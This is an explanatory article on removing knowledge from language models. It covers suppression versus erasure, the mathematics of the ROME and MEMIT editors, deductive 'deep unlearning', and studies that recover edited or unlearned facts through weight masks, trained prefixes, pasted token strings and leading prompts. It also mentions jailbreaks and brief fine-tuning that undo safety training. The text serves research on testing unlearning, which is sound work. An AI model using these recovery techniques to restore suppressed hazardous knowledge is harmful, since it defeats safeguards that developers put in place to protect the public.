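# Shallow and deep removal of knowledge from language models: why fact edits and low-rank adapters leave traces, and how to measure what remains

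## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if its training had never included certain material. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, that material could be someone's home address, a novel still in copyright, or instructions for growing a pathogen. A developer can't find and delete what a model has learned the way a database administrator deletes a record, because training spreads it over billions of numbers and leaves no index showing which numbers store what. Developers can change the model's answers fairly easily, but doing so may not remove the knowledge behind them.

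### How a model completes "Marie Curie discovered"

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the real next tokens more probable. The model acquires facts as a by-product of this process, because text about Marie Curie, for example, is easier to predict with weights that somehow encode her discovery of polonium and radium. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations or polite refusals, and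 usually changes the weights only a little.

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of layers. The model first splits "Marie Curie discovered" into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Every layer then adds something to each token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers use it to pass information to later layers. The vector after layer ℓ is

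x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention part and m(ℓ) from its MLP part.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It lets the position of "Curie" take in that the previous word was "Marie". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function that mutes weak responses, and multiplies by a second matrix. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, illustrates these steps with the basketball player Michael Jordan. The first matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, which activates a stored set of weights in the second matrix. These weights add features like "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the vector. Real models spread one feature over many neurons, but Beckmann argues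 that the weights still encode the association.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this kind of recall in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name in a band of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and the effect came from earlier layers. They also examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens for the vector at the end of the subject's name. By the upper layers, close to half of these were related to the subject, and the early MLP layers were the main source. In about 70% of predictions, attention in the upper layers then moved the right attribute to the last position.

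For "Marie Curie discovered", the MLP layers add associations such as physics, Paris, Nobel and radium to the vector at "Curie", and attention fetches the ones that fit "discovered". A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the vector at "Curie" is the same whether the next word is "discovered", "married" or "died". This matters a lot for removal because the model may well add "polonium" there even when nobody has asked about it.

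The model's last matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results over all tokens. For example, if the vocabulary contained only "radium", "polonium" and "America", with scores of 5, 4 and 0, their probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

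### Suppression and erasure

Subtracting 10 from the scores for "radium" and "polonium" raises the probability of "America" to about 99%. Anyone who judges the model by its answers would conclude that it has forgotten Curie's work, but every step before the last one runs as before. This is suppression, because the model stops giving the answer while its weights still hold the information needed to produce it. Erasure removes that information from the weights, so it can return only if the model learns it again.

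The residual stream makes suppression easy. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Fine-tuning can therefore leave the layers that recall polonium unchanged, since a small change in later layers can cancel what they write. Beckmann draws a related distinction between what is active while a model processes a particular text and what the weights store as a disposition that the right input can trigger. Suppression can reduce the activity, or only its effect on the answer, without changing the disposition.

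*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, where a method has weakened the knowledge in the model's internal representations without removing it. The survey also relates the levels to what an attacker can access: suppression holds against someone who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting has to hold against someone who has the weights. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and conclude from the evidence so far that the main methods meant for removal mostly end up suppressing knowledge too.

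How much this matters depends on who wants the knowledge gone. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people request erasure of their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent, but deleting a database entry doesn't remove it from a model that has memorised it. Copyright is another reason to remove knowledge. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they trained models on its articles. AI safety researchers worry more about expertise that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. That seems right only while the developer controls the weights. Once a company publishes them or sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can train the model further,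 which makes it especially risky to suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### The model that never saw the material

Researchers define successful removal by comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge. The full training set D consists of the forget set F, which is the material to remove, and the retain set R, which is everything else and whose knowledge the model must keep. The comparison model, called the retain model, is trained on R alone.

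Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, build their definition of unlearning on this comparison. Training involves randomness, so the same data yields a spread of possible models and not a single one. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same spread as training from scratch on R:

distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R)

Unlearning is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ. The distance can be measured over the models' weights or only over their behaviour on some set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard and use other names for refusals, fact edits and output filters. Most researchers use the word more loosely and will probably continue to.

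Under the strict standard, a retain model can still know facts that appear in F. If F contains one biography of Marie Curie and R contains another, the retain model will name polonium when a user asks which elements she discovered, and a correctly unlearned model should name it as well. A model that refuses every question about Curie would get a perfect score on a test that only counts missing answers, but it would behave quite unlike the retain model.

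For a small model, training again without F may be the best option. An early shortcut called SISA splits the training data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only on the shard that held the deleted item. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and each one would require another run. Yoon and colleagues add that a developer may lack the original training pipeline or detailed records of where the data came from. Most studies therefore use practical substitutes for a formal guarantee, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) note in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*.

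### Four senses in which removal can be deep

Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that Marie Curie discovered polonium from a model, and fine-tunes the model until it answers "I don't know" when asked "What did Marie Curie discover?" The model has passed one test but could still fail at least four others, and people who call a removal "deep" may be referring to any of them.

The simplest test is to reword the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes an attempt to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. After a constrained form of fine-tuning, the model responded to a prompt about Curie's collaborations by mentioning scientists who develop vaccines, as intended. But when given an opening about a favourite scientist, it described Pierre Curie as the discoverer of "radium and radon". (Radon is the model's own mistake.)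 The edit was meant to replace a fact, not delete it, but a tester who tried only the prompt about collaborations would have concluded that the old fact was gone.

Deduction, by contrast, can recover a target fact that the model no longer holds. Suppose a model has lost the link from Marie Curie to polonium but still holds that Pierre Curie discovered polonium with his wife, and that his wife was Marie. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can work out the missing one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call removal deep only if the target fact does not follow from the retained facts under a given set of logical rules. By that definition, deep removal of the link between Marie and polonium also requires removing at least one of the facts about Pierre.

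This can conflict with the retain-model standard. If only the sentence about Marie was in the forget set, a retain model would know both facts about Pierre, and the same deduction would be possible. That is not a failure by the standard of Yoon and colleagues, but it is for someone who wants the information out of reach. These are different goals, so a claim of "deep" removal means little until its author says which one it meets.

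A third possibility is to examine the model's internal states. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) defines depth as how far unlearning reaches into the model's internals, beyond its final outputs. In the example, the model answers "I don't know" while its vector at "Curie" still encodes polonium in the middle layers, much as it did before. Internal states exist only while the model processes text, so an inspector sees only what that text triggers. The weights may still hold an association that none of the inspector's prompts triggered. Finding no trace of the fact in the internal states is therefore good evidence of removal, but not proof.

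Developers can also test removal by measuring how much training it takes to restore the fact. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief further training almost restores the model's original performance on the forget set, and irreversible if a significant drop remains. They limit this training to about as much data as the forget set contains, because with enough data any model can relearn anything. A model never trained on text about polonium will learn the fact from a few sentences that state it, so quick relearning from those sentences is weak evidence that the fact remained unless a retain model learns it more slowly. The evidence is stronger if the developer trains the model only on other facts, such as Curie's schooling and her Nobel Prizes, and the model recovers the fact about polonium too. Since the new text didn't contain that fact, it must have come from the weights.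 Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even unrelated training data restored supposedly forgotten knowledge.

### Why fine-tuning might be expected to fall short

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, was early to argue that the usual ways of removing knowledge would tend to be shallow. Casper argued that fine-tuning supervises a model's behaviour and not its inner knowledge. The training signal depends on what the model outputs, so the network is under no strong pressure to lose the knowledge behind an answer it withholds.

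Casper already had a good deal of evidence. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training, kept extracting what developers had trained models to withhold. Several teams had undone safety training with a little extra fine-tuning, in one study with as few as ten examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also undo it. Studies of network internals suggested that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper around mechanisms built during pretraining. This evidence concerned safety training more than unlearning, but the two use much the same methods.

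Training on outputs can change what a network stores internally, since pretraining also supervises only outputs and still puts the knowledge in. The difference seems to be in the simplest solution to each task. A model can't predict millions of varied sentences about science well without storing some science, but it can fit a few thousand fine-tuning examples by learning when to reply "I don't know". This is a strong reason, though not a proof, to expect ordinary fine-tuning to remove knowledge only shallowly. It leaves open whether a broader or differently designed training signal would remove knowledge more deeply.

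Casper proposed that models in high-stakes uses should have little knowledge beyond what the job requires. Developers would curate the training data or use methods that act on the network's mechanisms directly. Casper also set demanding tests for such models. A model without knowledge useful for bioterrorism should fail an exam on making pathogens, whether the exam is in English or an obscure language. It should still fail under jailbreaks and after fine-tuning on a small amount of dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal states) should not be able to tell whether a described procedure for making a weapon would work. The model should still pass a school biology exam.

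In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing data from controlling capabilities, and think unlearning is much better suited to removing data. They consider privacy its most viable use because a request concerns specific, identifiable records. Even there they see a mismatch, since the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter while existing checks give only probabilities. They are more pessimistic about hazardous capabilities, writing that methods based on fine-tuning or basic parameter adjustments typically mask a capability and leave the neural patterns that enable it largely untouched. They also ask for evaluations that cover more than the removed content, including whether a model can rebuild a lost ability from the knowledge that remains.

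That last worry comes from the difference between a fact and a capability. The fact that Curie discovered polonium is one association between a name and a word, or at most a handful of associations. The abilities to write software and to attack it are more than lists of associations. Barez and colleagues describe capabilities as the product of many interacting pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects, and therefore as more widely distributed through the weights. A model that had lost every published exploit might still construct an exploit from ordinary programming concepts.

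The forget set for a capability is also much harder to define. Yoon and colleagues observe that WMDP, a widely used test with questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, doesn't correspond to any well-defined part of a training set. Without a forget set, there is no retain model to serve as the standard for real absence. Somebody also has to decide where the capability's boundary lies, since forgetting how to make bombs could mean losing the step-by-step instructions or losing a fair amount of chemistry.

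Removing a broad range of knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may no longer recognise and avoid them in its own work.

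## How single-fact editing works and why the old fact survives

Knowledge editing directly changes a few weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact or a batch of facts. Researchers can usually recover the old answer after an edit, even though editing seems the most likely of the low-compute methods to remove old knowledge. It targets the weights that appear to store a fact, whereas fine-tuning adjusts any weights that help the model produce the desired text. The mathematics of an edit largely explains why the old answer can be recovered.

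*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known editor. ROME changes one matrix in one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once, and many later editors build on it.

### Choosing the layer

ROME's designers first needed to know which layer to change. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model can't tell which building the prompt is about and will probably get the city wrong. The restoration run has the same noise, except that the researchers put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is how much it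 helps:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one restored vector) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one middle-layer vector at the last token of the subject's name raised it by up to 8.7 percentage points. The MLP layers seemed to be responsible, since restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

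The researchers got the MLP figure by restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing. This suggests that the model builds up a fact from contributions by many layers. The researchers still conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well, and ROME uses the same layer for every edit. The default in GPT-J is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which also reports surprising differences between locating facts by causal tracing and editing them. So a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the old fact was stored there, let alone only there.

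### Writing a new value for an old key

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the input vector to W at the last token of a subject's name. The output, v = Wk, is the value, and it encodes things the model associates with that subject. An edit might, for example, change the model's completion of "Marie Curie discovered" from "radium" to "krypton".

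To find the key k*, ROME runs the model on text ending in "Marie Curie" and reads the input vector to W. Earlier words slightly affect this vector, so ROME averages it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

To find the new value v*, ROME uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "krypton" when substituted for the MLP layer's output at "Curie". A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Marie Curie is a" close to what they were, so that changing one discovery doesn't also change the model's general description of Curie. The search doesn't change the weights. It makes krypton the most likely answer at the output without requiring any other layer to stop producing radium.

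The last step writes the pair into the matrix. Let K and V hold the old keys and values as columns. ROME looks for the matrix W' that disturbs the old pairs least while storing the new one exactly:

minimise ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*

If the original W was already the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector, and the new matrix satisfies W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Therefore

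W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and setting the result equal to v* gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of this fraction is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently gives. The denominator is a number that sets the scale. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that many other keys share.

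The added matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so its rank is one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer of a model someone has edited. It also limits what an edit can do. For any other key x, the layer's output changes by

Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀx

The second factor is a single number that measures how closely x matches the edited key. The edit adds some multiple of the same vector Λ for every input, and that multiple is zero when the input doesn't match at all.

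### An example in two dimensions

Let the key (1,0) stand for Marie Curie and (0,1) for William Ramsay, and let the value (1,0) stand for radium and (0,1) for krypton. If W is the identity matrix, it maps each scientist to an element they helped discover. Suppose C is also the identity, and we want to edit W so that Curie's key, k* = (1,0), returns krypton, v* = (0,1).

The layer currently gives Wk* = (1,0), so the gap v* − Wk* is (−1,1). The denominator is 1, which makes Λ = (−1,1), and the edited matrix is

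W' = [[1,0],[0,1]] + [[−1,0],[1,0]] = [[0,0],[1,1]]

Multiplying W' by (1,0) gives (0,1), so Curie now gets krypton. Multiplying it by (0,1) still gives (0,1), so Ramsay's output is unchanged. A key that overlaps with Curie's gets part of the change. For (0.6, 0.8), the output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This overlap lets an edit carry over to reworded prompts, whose keys are close to k*, but it can also change the outputs for similar subjects.

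The edit leaves other keys untouched, which is useful for Ramsay's key but a problem for any key that also leads to the fact being removed. Suppose the layer has a third key, (0,0,1), for Curie's birth name, Maria Skłodowska, and that it also leads to radium. The old matrix is then [[1,0,1],[0,1,0]], and the same edit turns it into [[0,0,1],[1,1,0]]. The edit overwrites this layer's old value for "Marie Curie", which now leads to krypton, but "Maria Skłodowska" still leads to radium.

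In a real model, the other route to the old fact may exist even when the prompt uses the same name. ROME edits only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Any of the other 47 may still add information about radium to the residual stream at "Curie", or help attention retrieve it from there. The edited layer then has to outweigh their contributions.

ROME edits facts very well by the usual measures. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested it on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for models to adopt. On 7,500 of these, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. In the Pierre Curie example, constrained fine-tuning failed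 on a reworded prompt, but the ROME-edited model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine.

ROME edits a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edit also leaves in place other facts from which someone could deduce the old answer.

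### Thousands of edits at once

Applying ROME again and again damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well for about 10 edits to GPT-J and had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000, the new answer beat the old one about half the time, and the model did no better on reworded prompts or neighbouring facts. Their own method, MEMIT, fits all the new pairs at once. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of M₁, the change to a layer's matrix W₀ is

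Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁

R contains the differences between the target values and the layer's current values. C₀ corresponds to ROME's C, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones.

MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs, so the result is a compromise between them and not an exact fit to each new pair. With W₀ and C₀ both equal to the identity, the edit from the two-dimensional example would give Curie's key the value (½,½), which is half radium and half krypton. Real edits come much closer to their targets. Still, when there are only a few edits, ROME's carry over better to reworded prompts, and Meng and colleagues think this is probably because ROME requires an exact fit.

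MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it finds the vector that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token and measures the gap between that vector and the current one. It edits layer 3 to close a sixth of this gap. Because this changes the input to every later layer, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. It continues up to layer 8, which closes the rest, so each layer contributes roughly the same amount. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with reworded prompts. The score for neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, a slightly larger drop than under ROME's single edits.

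A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits can change a matrix in as many as 1,000 independent directions. If old facts survived ROME only because a rank-one edit changes a single direction, MEMIT's edits should be much harder to undo.

### One mask that undoes most edits

In a May 2026 study, *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues looked for a small set of weights that edits in general depend on. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Each zero in the mask sets the corresponding edited weight to zero rather than restoring its original value.

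The researchers trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one, with penalties for zeroing more than a tenth of the weights or moving the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model. For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, trained a single mask to work on all of them, and tested it on 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, they trained the mask on one batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000. They did this for three models, training a new mask for each combination of model and method.

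| Method | Model | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before editing (unseen edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

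"Reversed" means only that the old answer became more probable than the new one again. Without the mask, this was true of at most 7% of edits, and of almost none in most settings. A stricter test is whether the model's top answer matches the unedited model's. With the masks, it did for 60 to 78% of unseen edits.

MEMIT's edits were about as reversible as ROME's, even though they can have a far higher rank and the mask covered only one of the edited layers. Low rank is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the old facts survived these edits.

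Holmov and colleagues attribute the result to what they call overattention. ROME's edited layer writes an exaggerated signal into the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, the layer contributed 0.13 to the answer's score for original facts and 4.55 for edited ones. The unedited model gave its answers an average probability of 4.5%, while the edited model gave the new answers 87%. The attention parts of later layers then added far more to the new answer's score than they had added to the old one's, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. In LLaMA-3.2, the surge in attention came mainly in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed this surge in both models. On this account, the later layers still process the old fact, but attention passes on the stronger new signal instead.

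There is strong evidence that the edit makes the vector at "Curie" larger, but it's less clear that attention moves away from the stored fact. The study measured how much the output of each attention part raised an answer's score. A larger vector could increase that number even if attention stayed on exactly the same tokens. Earlier work that Holmov and colleagues cite found excessive attention to edited names, so their explanation is plausible. Either way, the new answer would win because its signal is stronger, and the old fact would still be in the model.

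They also kept the mask on while making new ROME edits, and the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. Most edits therefore appear to depend on the same masked weights, but their conclusion that edits need these weights seems too strong, since 38% succeeded without them.

### Could the mask be supplying the answers?

One objection is that the old facts may have been gone and the mask put them back. The mask was trained to restore correct answers, and a grid with millions of entries can hold a lot of information.

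The held-out edits concern almost 1,700 subjects, and the mask wasn't trained on these facts, so it can't have memorised which answer belongs to which subject. But it could have learned to make common answers like "French" more probable in general, which would reverse some unseen edits without recovering any particular fact. The 3,000 training facts have only 236 distinct old answers, the 1,700 test facts have only 204, and both sets cover the same ten relations, such as a person's native language.

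Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. The mask for GPT-2 XL still reversed 77% of them, slightly fewer than before. The reversal rate for the LLaMA-3.2 mask fell from 79% to 59%, so part of its earlier success probably came from patterns specific to the training relations.

A cruder experiment in the same study involved no training on answers. It set to zero the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most, which reversed over 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. Because this method chooses weights by the size of the change, it can't have supplied the original facts.

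*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), from a rival team, provides more evidence by testing three unedited models on factual questions with and without a mask. If masks supplied correct answers, the models should have done better with them, but they did worse in 14 of 15 comparisons. GPT-2 XL answered 21.7% of the questions correctly without a mask and between 4.4% and 14.3% with one. Most of the recovered facts must therefore have been in the edited model already, although a bias towards common answers may inflate the reversal rates somewhat.

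### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Masking requires access to the weights, but sometimes a well-chosen prompt is enough to bring back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, 2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but reverts to the old one when certain text is placed before the prompt. They used three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president answered Joe Biden again when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

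With the Wikipedia opening, Llama 3 8B reverted to the old fact in 70.3% of cases after editing with PMET and 72.5% after AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that restricts each change so that it leaves other stored knowledge unchanged. The rates were lower for the older editors ROME (55%) and MEMIT (53%). With the question, the rates for all seven editors in the study were between 29% and 41%.

Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (another editor) had already reverted, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. The comparison between editors is more informative, though it rests on the same preselected cases. PMET and AlphaEdit did the least damage to unrelated facts, and they also reverted most often under the Wikipedia opening. MEND and plain fine-tuning did much more damage and reverted less. The pattern is weaker with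 the question, but the two-dimensional example would lead one to expect it, because an editor that protects every other key also protects keys that lead to the old answer.

To see what happens inside the model, Xie and colleagues used a form of activation patching, copying internal vectors from a run with the opening into a run without it. Copying vectors at the subject's last token had an effect mainly in early layers, where it weakened the new answer but didn't put the old one ahead. Copying vectors at the prompt's last token had an effect in later layers, where it did put the old answer ahead.

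The researchers traced this to certain attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, these included one head in layer 24, one in layer 27 and two in layer 31. Switching off all the heads that clearly favoured the old answer lowered that answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads are only part of the cause. Xie and colleagues found similar heads in a model that had undergone unlearning instead of editing.

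However, all three openings name the old answer or describe it at length. A model could copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt even if its weights no longer connected Biden with the presidency. Copying would also explain why late attention heads write the old answer. The reversions show that edits are fragile, but the masks are stronger evidence that the old fact survives in the weights.

Baser and colleagues avoided this problem in November 2026 by putting the same 16 trainable vectors in front of every prompt, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. They left the edited model's weights alone. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on facts outside that set. The model's top answer matched the unedited model's for 80% of the test facts, averaged over three models and five editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The One Mask method reached about 73% in the same comparison.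 Vectors trained on one editor's changes also worked on another's.

Using this prefix requires feeding vectors directly into the model, so the team also searched for 16 ordinary tokens with the same effect. These recovered 49% on average. Finding them requires a copy of the edited model and some facts it output correctly before the edit, but anyone can then paste the tokens into a normal text box.

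The formula for a rank-one edit suggests how a prefix could work. The edit's effect depends on how well the current key matches the edited one. The key at "Curie" depends on the words before it, so an unusual opening can shift it away from the keys the editor allowed for. In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the size of the vector the edit adds at the subject's last token by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

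But it fell by about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit can't fully explain why some old answers return and others don't. The edit may have destroyed the facts that didn't come back, or the prefix may interfere with some answers and would do so in an unedited model too.

The second possibility seems more likely, because the edited and unedited models behaved almost identically once both had the prefix. The cosine similarity of their final-layer vectors at the end of the prompt was about 0.99 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without the prefix. If the two models are that similar, a fact that fails to return in one probably also fails to return in the other. The study doesn't establish this, and Baser and colleagues say that their measurements don't prove a causal mechanism.

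The worry that the method itself supplies answers is also more serious for the prefix than for the masks. On unedited models, the prefix raised the average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues take this as a sign that models hold facts that ordinary prompts fail to draw out. They may be right, but training a prefix on 1,000 short factual answers could also teach a model to name a likely answer straight away, so some of the 80% may come from better guessing.

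### Editing as a way to unlearn

Even so, editing compares quite well with methods designed for unlearning. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat an unlearning request as an edit whose new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". They compared five editors with four common unlearning methods on two sets of questions, one about real-world facts from pretraining and the other about invented contracts they had just taught the models by fine-tuning.

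The main measure was ROUGE-1, here the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Llama 2 7B initially scored 0.82 on the real-world facts. After AlphaEdit, it scored 0.08 on the 40 facts to be forgotten and 0.69 on the others. After gradient difference, an unlearning method that trains the model to get the forget set wrong and the retain set right, it scored 0.30 and 0.62. AlphaEdit also did better on reworded questions, scoring 0.14 against gradient difference's 0.42.

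Other results were less favourable. On the invented contracts, AlphaEdit lowered the forget score to 0.05 but also lowered the retain score to 0.25, compared with 0.80 for gradient difference. WISE, the other editor that Li and colleagues recommend, did well with Llama 2 on real-world facts, but its retain score with Mistral 7B was 0.13. ROME and MEMIT made Llama 2 useless, with scores close to zero on everything.

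Li and colleagues improved the results of ROME and MEMIT by making fewer edits. Because many questions can share one refusal, they joined five questions into each prompt, which reduced 80 edits to 16. On a combined score where 2 is perfect and a broken model gets 1, ROME and MEMIT then reached 1.62 and 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60.

All their tests examined the model's output. Besides ROUGE-1, they measured the probability of the correct answer and how highly its tokens ranked, tried reworded questions, and asked 20 people to rate the refusals. These tests can't distinguish suppression from erasure, so the results don't conflict with the evidence that old facts survive. AlphaEdit did very well here, but its edits reverted in 72.5% of the cases Xie and colleagues selected, and Baser and colleagues recovered 80 to 85% of the facts it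 had replaced. Both groups studied edits that swapped one fact for another. An edit towards a refusal might be harder to undo, but AlphaEdit writes it into the weights in the same way.

Testing whether the old fact survives a WISE edit is hardly necessary, because WISE stores its edits in an added memory and preserves the original weights. Anyone who has the model's files can remove the memory and get the unedited model back.

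## Deducing a removed fact from the facts that remain

Even if a method erases a fact from a model's weights, other facts may still imply it. In the Harry Potter novels, Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister. A model that forgets this but still names Arthur Weasley as the father of each can deduce that they are siblings, and so can anyone who asks it who their fathers are. Making the model forget Ron's father as well wouldn't be enough if it still knows that Molly is the mother of both.

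A single fact is therefore a poor unit of removal, but people may want the model to keep the facts that support it.

### The smallest set of facts to remove

Wu and colleagues turn their definition of deep removal into a formula. Let K be the set of facts that the model knows before unlearning, and R a set of rules such as "people with the same father are siblings". The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains everything in K and everything that follows from it, however many times one has to apply the rules. A method that removes the facts U has deeply unlearned the target k if

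k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains of K without U. Removing all of K would meet this condition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set, U*. Removing U* makes the target impossible to deduce, but removing only part of U* does not.

One target can have several minimal sets. For example, a model might know ten facts, six of them about the Weasleys: Ron and Ginny are siblings, Arthur is Ron's father, Arthur is Ginny's father, Molly is Ron's mother, Molly is Ginny's mother, and Arthur and Molly are married. The other four are birth years and jobs. The rules are that people who share a father or a mother are siblings, and that the spouse of one parent is the other parent.

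To remove the sibling fact deeply, a developer could also remove both facts about Ron's parents, or both facts about Ginny's. Either choice gives a minimal set of three facts. Removing the facts about Ron's father and Ginny's mother isn't enough, because Ginny's mother can still be deduced from the facts that Ginny's father is Arthur and that Arthur is married to Molly. The developer would also have to remove the marriage, so this minimal set has four facts. The set with Ron's mother and Ginny's father also has four.

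Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall, the largest share of any minimal set that it removed, and its accuracy, the share of facts outside that set that it kept. With vertical bars for the number of facts in a set:

recall = max over all U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

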